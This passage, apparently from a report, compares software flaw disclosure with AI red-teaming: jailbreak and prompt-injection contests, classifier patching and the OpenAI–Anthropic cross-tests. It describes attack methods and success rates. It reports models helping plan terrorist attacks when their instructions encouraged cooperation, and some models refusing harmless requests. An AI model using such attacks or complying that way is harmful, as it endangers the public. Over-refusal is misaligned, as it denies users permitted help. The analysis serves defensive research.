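Gray Swan also withheld the identity of seven of the 22 models in the spring contest at their developers' request. All seven ranked between ninth and eighteenth, so the eight most robust models were all named. No model from Google DeepMind or Amazon appears by name on the scoreboard, though both companies had models in the contest.

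In December 2026 Gray Swan partly addressed these conflicts by launching the Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of automated safety tests. Gray Swan (2026) says that it pays for the tests itself, controls what it publishes and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, within 15 attacks, planted text compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and an open model from Nvidia 94.3% of the time. Nvidia had helped to develop 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks, so working with Gray Swan evidently doesn't guarantee a good score. Still, Gray Swan earns money from several of the developers it ranks, and its co-founder Zico Kolter sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*.

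### Who gets the attacks, and does anyone test again?

Pwn2Own gives each flaw to the vendor that can fix it. Gray Swan gave the developers that sponsored the spring contest the full set of attacks. After the late-2025 contest, it gave each participating developer only the attacks on its own models and on open models, while UK AISI and CAISI received everything. Attacks on Opus 4.5 were the most likely to work on other models, but Google and OpenAI would not have received them. A developer has an obvious reason to keep attacks on its own model from competitors, but those competitors may then continue to release models with a weakness that someone has already found.

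The public gets much less. Gray Swan released the testing software from the late-2025 contest, along with 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed on every closed model. Microsoft published the data from its own contest (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025, *LLMail-Inject*). Open data lets anyone check the judging and test new defences against the attacks, but attackers can read it too.

Players in the spring contest had to keep their attacks private until 30 days after it ended. One winner posted some of his on 8 May, two days after the restriction lapsed. These terms are much looser than those of the private bounties. As with a software disclosure deadline, players could publish whether or not the flaws had been fixed. Gray Swan's private contests for developers, however, require non-disclosure agreements.

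Developers can use the attacks to train their models as well as to test them. OpenAI trains its models on the attacks that GPT-Red finds, but neither contest paper reports what any developer did with the players' attacks. Gray Swan's use of them is also unclear. In the rules for the spring contest, it told players that it didn't train its defences on their attacks. Forbes later reported that it uses Arena data to train Shade, its automated attacker, and Cygnal, a filter it sells. The statement in the rules may have covered only that contest, or the policy may have changed.

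A large collection of attacks can be less useful for such training than it looks. After removing exact duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues still found 63 nearly identical attacks from one person that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small model separately on attacks from each of two automated tools. One tool had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282, but the model trained on the larger set was easier to hijack. The researchers attributed this partly to the tools rewording the same few tricks.

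Neither contest paper follows a single attack from discovery to repair. The closest thing to a retest is the later paper's comparison of two Gemini models. The collected attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The older model was at a disadvantage, since 344 of the 2,679 attacks were collected because they had worked on it. But even if all 344 had worked again, the other attacks would have worked on it about 37% of the time, so the newer model does seem harder to break with these attacks. The comparison doesn't show whether Google had trained on any of them or how Gemini 3 Pro would do against people looking for new ones.

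Gray Swan has repeated the prompt-injection contest several times in 2026, with new scenarios and the latest models. New scenarios stop developers from preparing for a known test, but they also make it hard to tell whether a lower success rate means safer models or harder tasks. Keeping one older model in every round would help distinguish between these explanations.

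## Does fixing flaws one by one make a system safer? OpenBSD and jailbreak patches

How much deadlines, bounties and contests improve security depends on how many flaws a product has. Reporting and fixing a flaw leaves attackers with noticeably fewer if the product had few to begin with, but achieves little if the supply is nearly endless, because attackers can find another. Researchers have argued since 2004 about which is true of software. The same question applies to jailbreaks, for which there is much less evidence.

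### Rescorla's case against looking for flaws

Security researcher Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, considered someone who has found a flaw that nobody else knows about. If they report it, the vendor releases a patch, and attackers who learn of the flaw that way break into machines that nobody has updated yet. Let $C_{pub}$ be the cost of those break-ins. If the finder keeps quiet, there is no harm unless an attacker finds the same flaw, which happens with probability $p_r$. The attacker then uses it secretly for a while, at a cost of $C_{priv}$, until someone notices and the public phase begins after all. Reporting the flaw therefore lowers the expected cost only if

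$$p_r\,(C_{priv}+C_{pub}) > C_{pub}.$$

If the secret phase costs half as much as the public one, $p_r$ has to exceed two thirds.

Rescorla linked $p_r$ to the number of flaws. If a program contains $V_{all}$ flaws and people find $V_{found}$ of them in its lifetime, $p_r$ is at most $V_{found}/V_{all}$. A program with few flaws should also yield them more and more slowly, because each find leaves fewer to discover. He modelled the rate of discovery at time $t$ as

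$$A e^{-t/\theta},$$

where $A$ is the starting rate and a larger $\theta$ means a slower decline. If the rate doesn't fall at all, the supply is practically endless and $p_r$ is close to zero.

He looked for a decline using data from ICAT, a US government index of vulnerabilities, which had usable records of 1,391 flaws in widely used programs. None of the four operating systems he examined individually, including Windows NT 4.0, showed a clear decline. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, only the 1999 group showed one. Pooling all the flaws gave a half-life of roughly two and a half years, but this figure exaggerates the decline because many of the programs were too new to contain old flaws.

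Rescorla thought even that half-life didn't justify reporting. If attackers would take years to find a flaw on their own, not reporting it postpones the harm, and economists count later harm as smaller. With a discount rate of 3% a year, reporting is worthwhile only if an attacker's discovery would cause at least 12% more damage than a researcher's report. At 12% a year, the figure is 52%. Rescorla thought even a 10% difference was unlikely, because flaws that attackers use tend to become known quickly.

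Rescorla saw no good evidence that disclosure embarrasses vendors into writing better software, and he left that possibility out of his analysis. He also couldn't measure how hard people were looking, and a rise in effort can hide a fall in the number of flaws left to find. A reader of a cryptography mailing list objected that researchers often find the same flaws, and Rescorla (2004) replied that the question was open and needed more study. The duplicate reports that Chromium and Firefox receive show that the probability of rediscovery, $p_r$, isn't close to zero for those browsers, although people probably rediscover mainly the easy flaws.

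### The reply from OpenBSD

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter replied with better data on a single system, OpenBSD. The developers of this free operating system have long prioritised security, so if its flaws weren't getting scarcer, those of less careful projects presumably weren't either. The study covered 15 versions over seven and a half years, from version 2.3 in May 1998 to version 3.7. Ozment and Schechter also traced when each of 140 flaws had entered the source code, and found that 87 were already in version 2.3. By concentrating on those 87, they could study a set of flaws that new code didn't add to.

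Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the study to 28 in the second, a decline that was statistically significant by the end of the sixth year. Only one of the seven models tested fitted the data acceptably. Under this model, people were finding one old flaw every 20 days at the start and one every 42 days at the end. It assumes that each find lowers the rate of discovery by a fixed proportion, here slightly under 1%.

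Progress was slow, since half of the 87 flaws took at least 2.6 years to find. This median is a lower bound because the count leaves out old flaws that nobody had found by the end of the study. It isn't a half-life, because an exponential curve didn't fit the data.

The model also gives an estimate that people had found 67.6% of the old flaws, but this figure is harder to trust because the model, in its standard form, has no upper limit on the number of flaws. It assumes that people keep finding them at ever longer intervals. OpenBSD's record is therefore good evidence that people found old flaws less often over time, but it doesn't establish that the flaws were running out.

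Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure effort either, so people may simply have lost interest in the old code. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) reports that the project behind the encryption library OpenSSL found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities by the end of 2016, after a serious flaw called Heartbleed drew attention to it in 2014. The low count before Heartbleed may only have meant that few people were looking. In *Software Security Economics*, Neuhaus and Plattner (2012) found that the number of people committing security fixes at Mozilla changed in proportion to the number of fixes, so a falling count there could reflect fewer people as easily as fewer flaws.

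Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD study to 2020 and added nine years of Firefox data. Known flaws per line of code fell in both, but newly written code wasn't reliably safer. Some of the fall may only reflect that people had the least time to find flaws in the newest releases.

### Patches that leave a way back in

A patch reduces the number of flaws only if it works. Ozment and Schechter counted a flaw as fixed from the first attempt to repair it, even when that attempt failed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in many companies' products, has found that attackers often benefit from failed repairs. Its *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020* (2021) reports that a quarter of the zero-days detected in attacks that year were closely related to flaws that were already public.

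That was six out of 24, and Dark Reading (2021) reports that another three targeted flaws that vendors had patched poorly. CyberScoop reports that some attackers had changed only a line or two of an old exploit. Some vendors had blocked the researchers' demonstration exploit without fixing the underlying weakness.

The problem continued in 2022. Maddie Stone (2022) of Project Zero counted 18 exploited zero-days in the first half of the year, at least nine of which were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. For the whole year, Google's *The ups and downs of 0-days* reports that 17 of 41 were variants. A flaw can also return after a complete patch. In another post, Stone (2022) describes one that its vendor fully fixed in 2013 and that attackers were exploiting in 2022.

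These shares cover only detected attacks, and defenders who know one flaw may be better at spotting its relatives. The yearly totals are even harder to interpret. Google (2023) notes that a total can fall because detection has slowed or because attackers need fewer zero-days, and that it rises when vendors are more open. The total also depends on whose data it includes. Stone and Sadowski (2024), in *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023*, report 97 zero-days for 2023, over 50% more than in 2022. The rise would be 137% from the 41 originally reported for 2022, so Google had probably revised that figure upwards after pooling its data with those of Mandiant, its security subsidiary.

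Still, the variants matter, because an attacker who can reuse most of an old exploit has no reason to develop one from scratch. Stone (2022), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, says the team's aim is to make zero-days take more effort for attackers, which is possible even if nobody can ever find them all. A patch that blocks one exploit but leaves close variants working does almost nothing toward that aim.

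### Five ways to fix a jailbreak

A developer that receives a jailbreak report has several options. The speeds in this table are rough estimates, because developers rarely publish them.

| Fix | Speed | How far it generalises | Cost to harmless users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block a string or pattern | Hours | Barely beyond the reported wording | Few refusals if the pattern is narrow |
| Retrain a classifier | Days | Often to variants of the same technique | More refusals on similar topics |
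| Retrain the model | Weeks or months | Possibly far, but hard to predict | A more cautious model in general |
| Change the product | Days to months | To every attack that needs the feature | Few refusals, but everyone loses the feature |
| Ban accounts | Minutes to days | Not to other attackers | None, except for people banned by mistake |

Blocking a jailbreak's exact wording is like blocking a demonstration exploit in software. It is worth doing when the jailbreak is spreading on social media, because many people will paste it unchanged, but someone who understands why it works can reword it.

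Retraining a classifier covers more attacks, but the developer has to choose how many harmless requests to block along with them, as Anthropic did after the Fable 5 report. Classifiers also add computation, though Anthropic says the increase has fallen from 23.7% with its first classifiers to about 1% with its newest.

Retraining the model takes longer because the developer has to check that nothing else got worse. The new training may also help against attacks nobody has reported, but outsiders can't easily check this because so much else changes between models.

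Changing the product can remove a whole class of attacks. For instance, some jailbreaks need very long prompts, so a limit on prompt length would stop all of them, but it would also hinder people who work with long documents. Bans are more selective because they stop a particular person, but others can still use the same technique. They are most useful against attackers who need many attempts and can't easily open new accounts.

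Rescorla's argument is weaker for models that run on the developer's servers. His $C_{pub}$ arises because a patch tells attackers about a flaw while many machines still have it. He acknowledged in a footnote that the calculation would differ for a vendor that could fix flaws without revealing them. This is seldom possible with shipped software, because attackers can compare the old version with the new one. An AI developer can easily hide a fix to its classifier, since customers never receive the classifier. If a private report leads to a quiet and complete fix, $C_{pub}$ is close to zero, and even a small chance of rediscovery makes the report worthwhile. But with a nearly endless supply of flaws, the benefit is also small, and the developer may have better uses for its staff.

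None of this helps once a developer has released a model's weights. Anyone with a copy can run it without the filter or the classifier, and has no account for the developer to ban. The developer can release a safer version but can't recall the old one. Someone looking for harmful answers will prefer the old version, unlike an administrator, who wants the patch for sudo. So reporting jailbreaks doesn't reduce the number that work on a released model.

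### Blocking a class of jailbreaks from one example

The most encouraging evidence for fixing jailbreaks one at a time comes from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). It proposed that developers should accept that some jailbreaks will succeed, and should concentrate on blocking each kind soon after it appears. It tested this with six known jailbreak strategies against three models, GPT-4o and two small open ones, each with a classifier that screened prompts.

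The defender saw as few as one successful example of each strategy. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, aimed at different harmful requests, and the defender used these to update the safeguard. The researchers compared five ways of updating it, testing each one against new attacks using the same strategies and against altered versions the defender had never seen.

Retraining the classifier worked best. With one example per strategy, attack success fell by 99.6% on the same strategies and by 93.6% on the altered ones. Without the imitations, the retrained classifier let through 12% of attacks across both sets, compared with about 1.3% with the full number of them. String filters, which a language model wrote from the same examples, cut attack success more than fifteenfold on the same strategies but did much worse on the altered ones.

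A 93.6% reduction is a large gain from a single example. If attempts are independent and rarely succeed, an attacker needs about 16 times as many for the same chance of getting an answer.

The study probably overstates how well rapid response works, for two reasons. First, the altered attacks were ready in advance, so no attacker studied the new classifier and adjusted to it. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know the method might find ways around it. Second, the study's design partly explains why harmless users were little affected. The researchers set the classifier's threshold to keep refusals at their previous level, and they measured refusals on ChatGPT conversations from a collection that excludes inappropriate content. Such a collection contains few of the borderline requests that biology students and security engineers make, and a classifier is most likely to be wrong about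 those.

The method also assumes that the developer will notice a successful jailbreak before it does much harm. That is reasonable when attackers use a technique repeatedly on long projects, but the method doesn't help when one answer is enough to cause a disaster.

### Hundreds of jailbreaks, or a few weaknesses

There is little later evidence on whether such fixes last. Nasr and colleagues recruited adaptive attackers to test finished defences, whereas rapid response relies on updating a defence after every new attack.

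Anthropic's rounds of testing come closer, because the company changed its classifiers in response to what attackers had found. The measured number of attempts per high-risk jailbreak nearly quadrupled between the older system and the newest, to 198,000. But that figure is based on a single jailbreak, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 36,000 attempts to almost eight million, so the true number may not have risen at all. Any improvement would also come more from the redesigned classifiers than from patches for individual jailbreaks.

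Barton-Cooper and Gleave report tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, which is the evidence that the supply is inexhaustible. If each jailbreak needed its own fix, a developer could work for months and still leave plenty for attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are still optimistic about fixes, which is consistent with this finding because of how the jailbreaks arose.

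The jailbreaks were combinations of simple public techniques. Twenty techniques can form 1,140 different sets of three, and if a developer makes one technique useless, 171 of those sets lose a component. Hundreds of universal jailbreaks might therefore come from a handful of weaknesses. Ozment and Schechter had the same difficulty when counting software flaws, and they treated closely related flaws as one if people reported them within a few days of each other. A few good fixes to the shared techniques could stop most of the jailbreaks, but a developer that patches each jailbreak individually will keep finding new ones.

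The other two models held up better, which fits the view that a developer can remove the easiest jailbreaks and make the rest harder. The result also counts against the view that all effort is wasted, unless the search happened to suit two of the models better.

OpenBSD's flaws became rarer in code that stayed mostly the same, with at least 61% of the lines in the last version studied unchanged from the first. Jailbreaks are also harder to reduce because AI developers replace the whole model, often within a year, and some of the new model's weaknesses will be new. A fix inside the old model may be lost, while a classifier or a collection of past attacks can carry over to the next one. Lasting progress may therefore depend more on what a developer keeps between models than on how fast it patches each one.

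### How to tell the two apart

A count of reported jailbreaks can't show whether fixing them one by one makes an AI system safer, for the same reasons that yearly totals of zero-days can't show this for software. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to publish how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are and how long fixes take. That would be useful, but without a measure of how much effort goes into finding jailbreaks, a fall in reports might just mean that fewer people were trying.

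One way to estimate the size of the supply is to let two teams attack the same unchanged model separately and see how much their findings overlap. If they find $n_1$ and $n_2$ distinct weaknesses, and $m$ of these are the same, the total is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}.$$

Suppose one team finds 40 weaknesses and the other finds 30. If they have 12 in common, the estimated total is about 100, which a developer could hope to work through, but if they have only one in common, it is about 1,200. Both teams will tend to find the easy weaknesses, so the true total is probably higher. The estimate also depends on deciding which jailbreaks exploit the same weakness. In 2004, Rescorla proposed a related test for software that measures how quickly other people rediscover a known set of flaws.

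The effort needed to find a jailbreak has to be measured separately. Researchers could have attackers of similar skill work on successive versions of a safeguard, with an older version in every round for comparison, and record the hours spent per new weakness, much as UK AISI has timed its experts. The developer would also have to keep refusals of harmless requests constant, on both borderline and ordinary topics, since it can always make jailbreaks harder to find by refusing more. The size of the bounty needed to attract a report would be a cheaper but rougher indicator.

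If finding a new jailbreak takes as many hours after many rounds of fixes as it did before, patching individual jailbreaks is mostly wasted effort. If it takes longer, but two teams still find mostly different jailbreaks, then a huge number remain but fewer are easy to find. That would be enough to stop attackers with little time or skill, though probably not a well-funded group that needs only one jailbreak.

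## Project Zero and developers that test each other's models

Some people who look for flaws in a product work for its maker's competitors. Since July 2014, Google has paid a full-time team, Project Zero, to find flaws in widely used software, most of which belongs to other companies. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic did something similar by testing each other's AI models. A competitor has experts and money that most independent researchers lack, but it also has commercial reasons to exaggerate or keep quiet about what it finds.

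### Why Google looks for other companies' flaws

Evans (2014) announced Project Zero as an extension of part-time research by Google employees that had helped uncover Heartbleed. Cluley, in *Google's Project Zero*, quotes Evans's promise to hire the best researchers and devote "100% of their time" to security across the internet.

Google also benefits directly, because it depends on software it doesn't control. In late 2009 attackers broke into Google's network using an unpatched flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer. Schoen (2022), of Project Zero, notes that Apple allowed only its own browser engine, WebKit, on iPhones, so people who used Chrome there relied on Apple's patches. The team also helps Google recruit. Its researchers largely choose their own targets and publish what they find, which an exploit broker wouldn't allow.

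Project Zero applies the same deadlines to Google's products as to everyone else's, though some people suspect that Google also enjoys embarrassing its rivals. The team gives Google no advance notice of flaws in outside software that Google uses. Of the 376 flaws it reported from 2019 to 2021 under its standard deadline, 26% went to Microsoft, 23% to Apple and 16% to Google. Microsoft and Apple make the most widely used desktop systems, so they would rank high on any such list. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed six reports that were past their deadline and still unfixed. Five concerned Google's Android system or Pixel phones, and two of those dated from 17 March.

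### The 90-day deadline and its revisions

For more than a decade before Project Zero, Google's researchers let vendors decide when a flaw became public. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero's policy FAQ (2019, last updated July 2025). The new team gave vendors 90 days and then published the details, whether or not a patch existed. If attackers were already using a flaw, the vendor got seven days. The team's main argument for urgency is that attackers regularly find the same flaws as researchers. The chance of this happening is the rediscovery probability in Rescorla's model, though the team can't measure it for its own reports.

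In January 2015 Project Zero published a Windows 8.1 flaw when its 90 days ran out, although Microsoft had asked Google to wait and was due to release the patch two days later with its monthly updates. Chris Betz, who ran Microsoft's Security Response Center, complained that the decision felt less like a principle than a "gotcha", and that customers might suffer for it. The following month the team began to offer a 14-day extension to any vendor that committed to releasing a patch within that time. Microsoft had a good case for two more days, and the extension addressed its complaint while keeping a fixed limit, so that vendors couldn't keep delaying publication by asking for a little longer.

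The team has also changed how long it waits after a fix to publish the details of a flaw. The table shows the timing under each version of the rules.

| Rules | Fixed on day 20 | Fixed on day 100, with an extension | Not fixed, no extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until 2019 | Day 20 at the earliest | Some time after day 100 | Day 90 |
| 2020 | Day 90 | Day 100 | Day 90 |
| Since 2021 | Day 50 | Day 120 | Day 90 |

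In 2020, the team hoped to reward early patches, since a vendor that finished on day 20 gave its users 70 days to install the patch before the details came out (Willis, 2020). The team also wanted vendors to use the time for thorough repairs. But vendors didn't become much faster, and they still complained that details appeared before most users had updated (Willis, 2021). Since 2021 the team has therefore waited 30 days after a fix to publish the details. A vendor that patches on day 20 now gets no more installation time than one that patches on day 85, so the rules no longer reward speed within the 90 days, though the 2020 trial suggests that this reward had little effect. The 2021 rules also let vendors ask for three extra days on a flaw under attack.

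Willis expected to cut the limits to 84 and 28 days in 2022, and to keep shortening them after that. In July 2025 they were still 90 and 30 days.

### How fast vendors fix what the team reports

Schoen's figures cover flaws that the team reported from 2019 to 2021 and that vendors have since fixed.

| Vendor | Flaws | Fixed by day 90 | Fixed in the extension | Later | Average days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
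| Apple | 84 | 73 | 7 | 4 | 69 |
| Microsoft | 80 | 61 | 15 | 4 | 83 |
| Google | 56 | 53 | 2 | 1 | 44 |
| Linux | 25 | 24 | 0 | 1 | 25 |
| Oracle | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 109 |
| All vendors | 346 | 294 | 34 | 18 | 61 |

The average fell from 67 days in 2019 to 52 in 2021, but the big vendors contributed little to this. About two thirds of the fall came from a mixed group of smaller vendors, and Schoen warns that the team may have chosen different targets within that group. If Apple, Microsoft, Google and Linux had received the same mix of reports in both years, their combined average would have fallen only from about 68 days to 62.

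The team's lifetime record looks better than it is for a similar reason. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5% of flaws on time, and 96.9% of those reported since the two-week extension began in February 2015. These totals imply that vendors missed the deadline for 17% of the earlier flaws and 3% of the later ones. Most of the difference comes from counting fixes made within the extension as on time, since about 15% of the later flaws were still unpatched on day 90.

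So the largest gain probably came when the team first imposed a deadline, at least for vendors that had been taking six months. Since then, some vendors seem to have timed their fixes to the deadline rather than fixing flaws sooner. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* lists 12 Windows flaws the team reported in the second half of 2025. Microsoft took an average of 90 days to fix them, and more than 90 for seven of them. The deadline model predicts this timing when a vendor would prefer to patch later than the deadline allows.

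These figures don't show how vendors treat other researchers. Schoen suspects that vendors respond faster to Project Zero because they trust its reports and know it will publish. The FAQ acknowledges that some vendors put Project Zero's reports ahead of reports without deadlines, so part of the improvement may come from making other researchers wait longer. The team would like those researchers to set deadlines too. That would remove the unfair advantage, but a vendor with a fixed number of engineers still couldn't prioritize every report.

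### Announcing a flaw without describing it

Writing a patch often takes less time than getting it to users. In Schoen's data, WebKit's developers published a fix about 12 days after a report, but Apple took another 61 days to ship it. Anyone who read WebKit's public code in the meantime could find the flaw. The delay can be longer on phones, because a chip maker may fix its driver months before a phone maker passes the fix on to customers.

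In July 2025 the team began a trial meant to shorten that wait. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces which vendor received the report, which product is affected and when the deadline expires (Willis, 2025). Phone makers can then ask their suppliers about a fix they might not have heard of. The same policy applies to flaws found by Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding them.

Willis argues that this doesn't help attackers, because the team withholds all technical details and everyone knows that complex software has flaws. That is convincing for a single report but less so for many. By 3 November 2026, the public list had 30 open reports about Apple's image-handling code. Skilled attackers already knew that such code is a good place to look, but they can learn from the list how much there is to find.

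The team also wants to measure how long a fix takes to reach users, but the trial has produced little data on this so far. Of the 57 reports from 2026 listed as closed, only 11 have a date on which the team knew that a user's device was protected.

Project Zero argues that even full publication of an unfixed flaw rarely helps attackers in the short term. The team usually publishes one part of an attack that needs several, and anyone able to build the rest could probably find another flaw. The honeypot study from the early 2000s found more attacks after publication, but it covered a random sample of flaws, many of them perhaps easier to exploit than Project Zero's. Project Zero's argument mostly fails for jailbreaks, because a working jailbreak is usually a complete attack.

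### OpenAI and Anthropic exchange tests

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. Both published their findings on 27 August. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* called it a rare collaboration between rivals. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

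Each company relaxed some of the filters that operate outside its models, which would have interfered with the tests. The results therefore mostly reflect the models' training, and someone using ChatGPT or the Claude app might have run into further safeguards. Much of the exercise was unrelated to jailbreaks. For example, both companies tested whether models would deceive or sabotage, and Anthropic tested whether they would flatter users.

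OpenAI's main jailbreak test combined 60 forbidden questions with about 20 known techniques. Its score averages over only the most harmful tenth of attempts, so resisting the easy ones doesn't raise a model's score. The four reasoning models (o3, o4-mini and the two Claude models) resisted well, though each failed a few times. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did clearly worse. Both Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini, but after reading a large selection of the failures, OpenAI's staff concluded that most of this gap came from mistakes by the automatic grader. It tended to mark a tactful refusal as a success for the attacker, and Claude models refused tactfully more often.

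In another test, the model had to coach a student through a mathematics problem without revealing the answer, while the student made up reasons for the model to reveal it. o3 and o4-mini did very well, as did Sonnet 4 with reasoning off, which beat Opus 4 with reasoning on by a wide margin. As in Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest, more reasoning didn't always make a model more robust.

Anthropic had a version of Claude play the user in about 1,250 long conversations, and another copy of Claude scored the results. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with clearly harmful requests, including plans for terrorist attacks, when their standing instructions encouraged cooperation. In most cases the simulated user only had to ask. Opus 4 resisted more, and Sonnet 4 and o3 were the most cautious. In a separate test, an automated tester chose its own approach and ran 50 times against each model. o3 did no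 better than the Claude models there, so its good result in the first test depended partly on the tester and its method.

The companies also recorded refusals. Anthropic found that o3 refused requests inappropriately in about 4% of Anthropic's extreme scenarios, and Sonnet 4 in less than 1%. OpenAI reported that Claude models declined as many as 70% of the questions in its tests of factual accuracy without web search. These were different kinds of refusal, since Claude declined questions to avoid wrong answers, whereas o3 refused requests it treated as dangerous.

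Both reports warn against ranking the models precisely. OpenAI had developed some of its tests by attacking its own models, so those tests may have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. Anthropic had built its software for Claude, which caused GPT-4o and o3 to make tool-use errors in about 6% of conversations. Anthropic also used a Claude model as the judge, although the judge usually wasn't told which model it was scoring.

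Each company assessed its own new model, and neither reported that its rival had checked a fix. Anthropic tested Opus 4.1, its next model, and found significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on flattery. OpenAI said that GPT-5, launched in early August, was much better at resisting misuse. These results covered only the new models, so customers still using GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's API had no assurance that anything had changed.

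### Consent, deadlines, publication and checking

| | Project Zero | The 2025 exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Does the maker have to agree? | No | Yes, and it relaxed some filters |
| Is there a deadline for a fix? | 90 days, or seven if attackers are using the flaw | None announced |
| Who decides what to publish? | The finder, under fixed rules | Each tester, after showing its results to the other |
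| Can the finder check a fix? | Yes, with the patched software | Only with renewed access to the model |

Project Zero doesn't need Microsoft's agreement because it can examine Windows on its own computers, whereas OpenAI can reach Claude only through Anthropic's servers. Consent made the exercise more informative, since an outsider couldn't have switched off the filters, but it also lets either company decline next time. Anthropic expects such joint work to remain a small part of its testing because it takes a lot of organising and each company knows its rival's models less well than its own. It would rather publish its tests for anyone to use. That would reach more developers, but they could also train their models to pass the tests.

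A 90-day deadline would be harder to apply to the two companies' findings. Project Zero can identify a specific flaw and check whether a patch removes it. A finding such as "GPT-4.1 is too willing to help with dangerous requests" describes a tendency, so the companies would have to agree in advance on how much improvement counts as a fix. Instead, they could set a date to repeat the tests and publish both sets of results.

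Project Zero's researchers often suggest a patch and review the vendor's, and they have caught patches that were incomplete or introduced a new flaw. The nearest equivalent for a model would be to let the rival rerun its tests on the repaired version before release. OpenAI could tell Anthropic whether the old attacks still worked on Claude, even though it couldn't write the patch itself.

Developers can also warn each other without publishing anything. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. A jailbreak that works on several companies' models is an obvious thing to share. But members share this information privately, so outsiders can't easily tell how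 often they warn each other or how quickly the recipients act. A developer that ignores a warning also faces none of the publicity that Project Zero can impose.

### Whether rivals can be trusted to test each other

Two companies that test each other have a reason to be gentle, because each knows the other will publish too. They could settle on mild conclusions without discussing it. OpenAI and Anthropic exchanged results before release. Anthropic says this was to avoid major misunderstandings, but it also gave each company a chance to object. The published reports weren't especially mild. Anthropic wrote that OpenAI's models had helped plan terrorist attacks during testing, and OpenAI reported tests in which Claude beat OpenAI's models. Readers can't know what either company left out, though.

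Conversely, a company might exaggerate a competitor's failures. This is hard to do with a working exploit, and Project Zero says it rarely disagrees with vendors about severity. With jailbreaks, a tester can make a rival look bad just by trusting a poor grader. OpenAI could have published its lower scores for Claude without comment, but it corrected the impression they gave because its staff had read the answers. A less scrupulous company might not have read them. Publishing the answers, with dangerous details removed, would let the other company check the grading.

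Project Zero limits both problems by leaving itself little discretion. It has extended a deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases, so a vendor can't easily bargain for leniency or claim that Google has singled it out. The longest wait from report to publication was 216 days, for the Spectre and Meltdown processor flaws. Developers could adopt similar rules by setting the tests, the grading and the publication date before anyone sees a result. Alternatively, an outside body could run the tests. OpenAI's report describes the US and UK government institutes as particularly useful for making such tests more standard.

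Terms of use are a practical obstacle to developers testing each other's models. A developer can forbid customers to attack its safeguards or use its model to build a competing one, and can close the account of a rival that does either. Weeks before the two reports came out, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests and benchmarks, so a company can apparently enforce its terms and still make an exception for testing. But a company that grants exceptions case by case can withdraw them when it dislikes the results.

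A written safe harbour that covers competitors would be more dependable. Developers have some reason to hesitate, since a rival could collect a model's answers under the pretext of testing and train its own model on them. Limiting requests and banning training on the answers would reduce that risk. Developers can also find each other's flaws outside joint exercises. Amazon, which trains its own models, later found a bypass in Anthropic's Fable 5.

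## Governments as finders: the US equities process and the AI security institutes

Google gives up little when it reports a Windows flaw to Microsoft, because it has no plans to break into Windows. A government may want to use the flaw for spying. The hospitals and banks it wants to protect run much the same software as the foreign ministries it spies on, so a patch closes the flaw for all of them. If the government doesn't report the flaw, its own spies can still use it, but so can anyone else who finds it.

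In the United States, this conflict exists within a single agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and also helps protect the government's most sensitive systems. According to IBTimes UK's *NSA will continue to disclose zero-day bugs under Trump... for now*, the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, routinely keep some zero-days for offensive use. Rob Joyce led the NSA's hacking unit before he became the White House's cybersecurity coordinator. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017), he saw a choice between releasing what the government finds and keeping some flaws to use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked".

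### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government has had the Vulnerabilities Equities Process since 2010 to decide whether to disclose the software vulnerabilities it knows about or keep them for its own use. It kept most details of the process secret until it published a charter on 15 November 2017. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) presents the charter as a response to demands for openness, which grew after a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA attack tools.

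The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) applies to flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known. A flaw goes through these steps:

1. The agency that found the flaw submits it to a secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends either disclosing it or keeping it.
2. The secretariat notifies the other participating agencies within one business day.
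3. Any agency with a stake in the flaw has five business days to agree or object. If it objects, specialists from the agencies involved have seven business days to reach a compromise.
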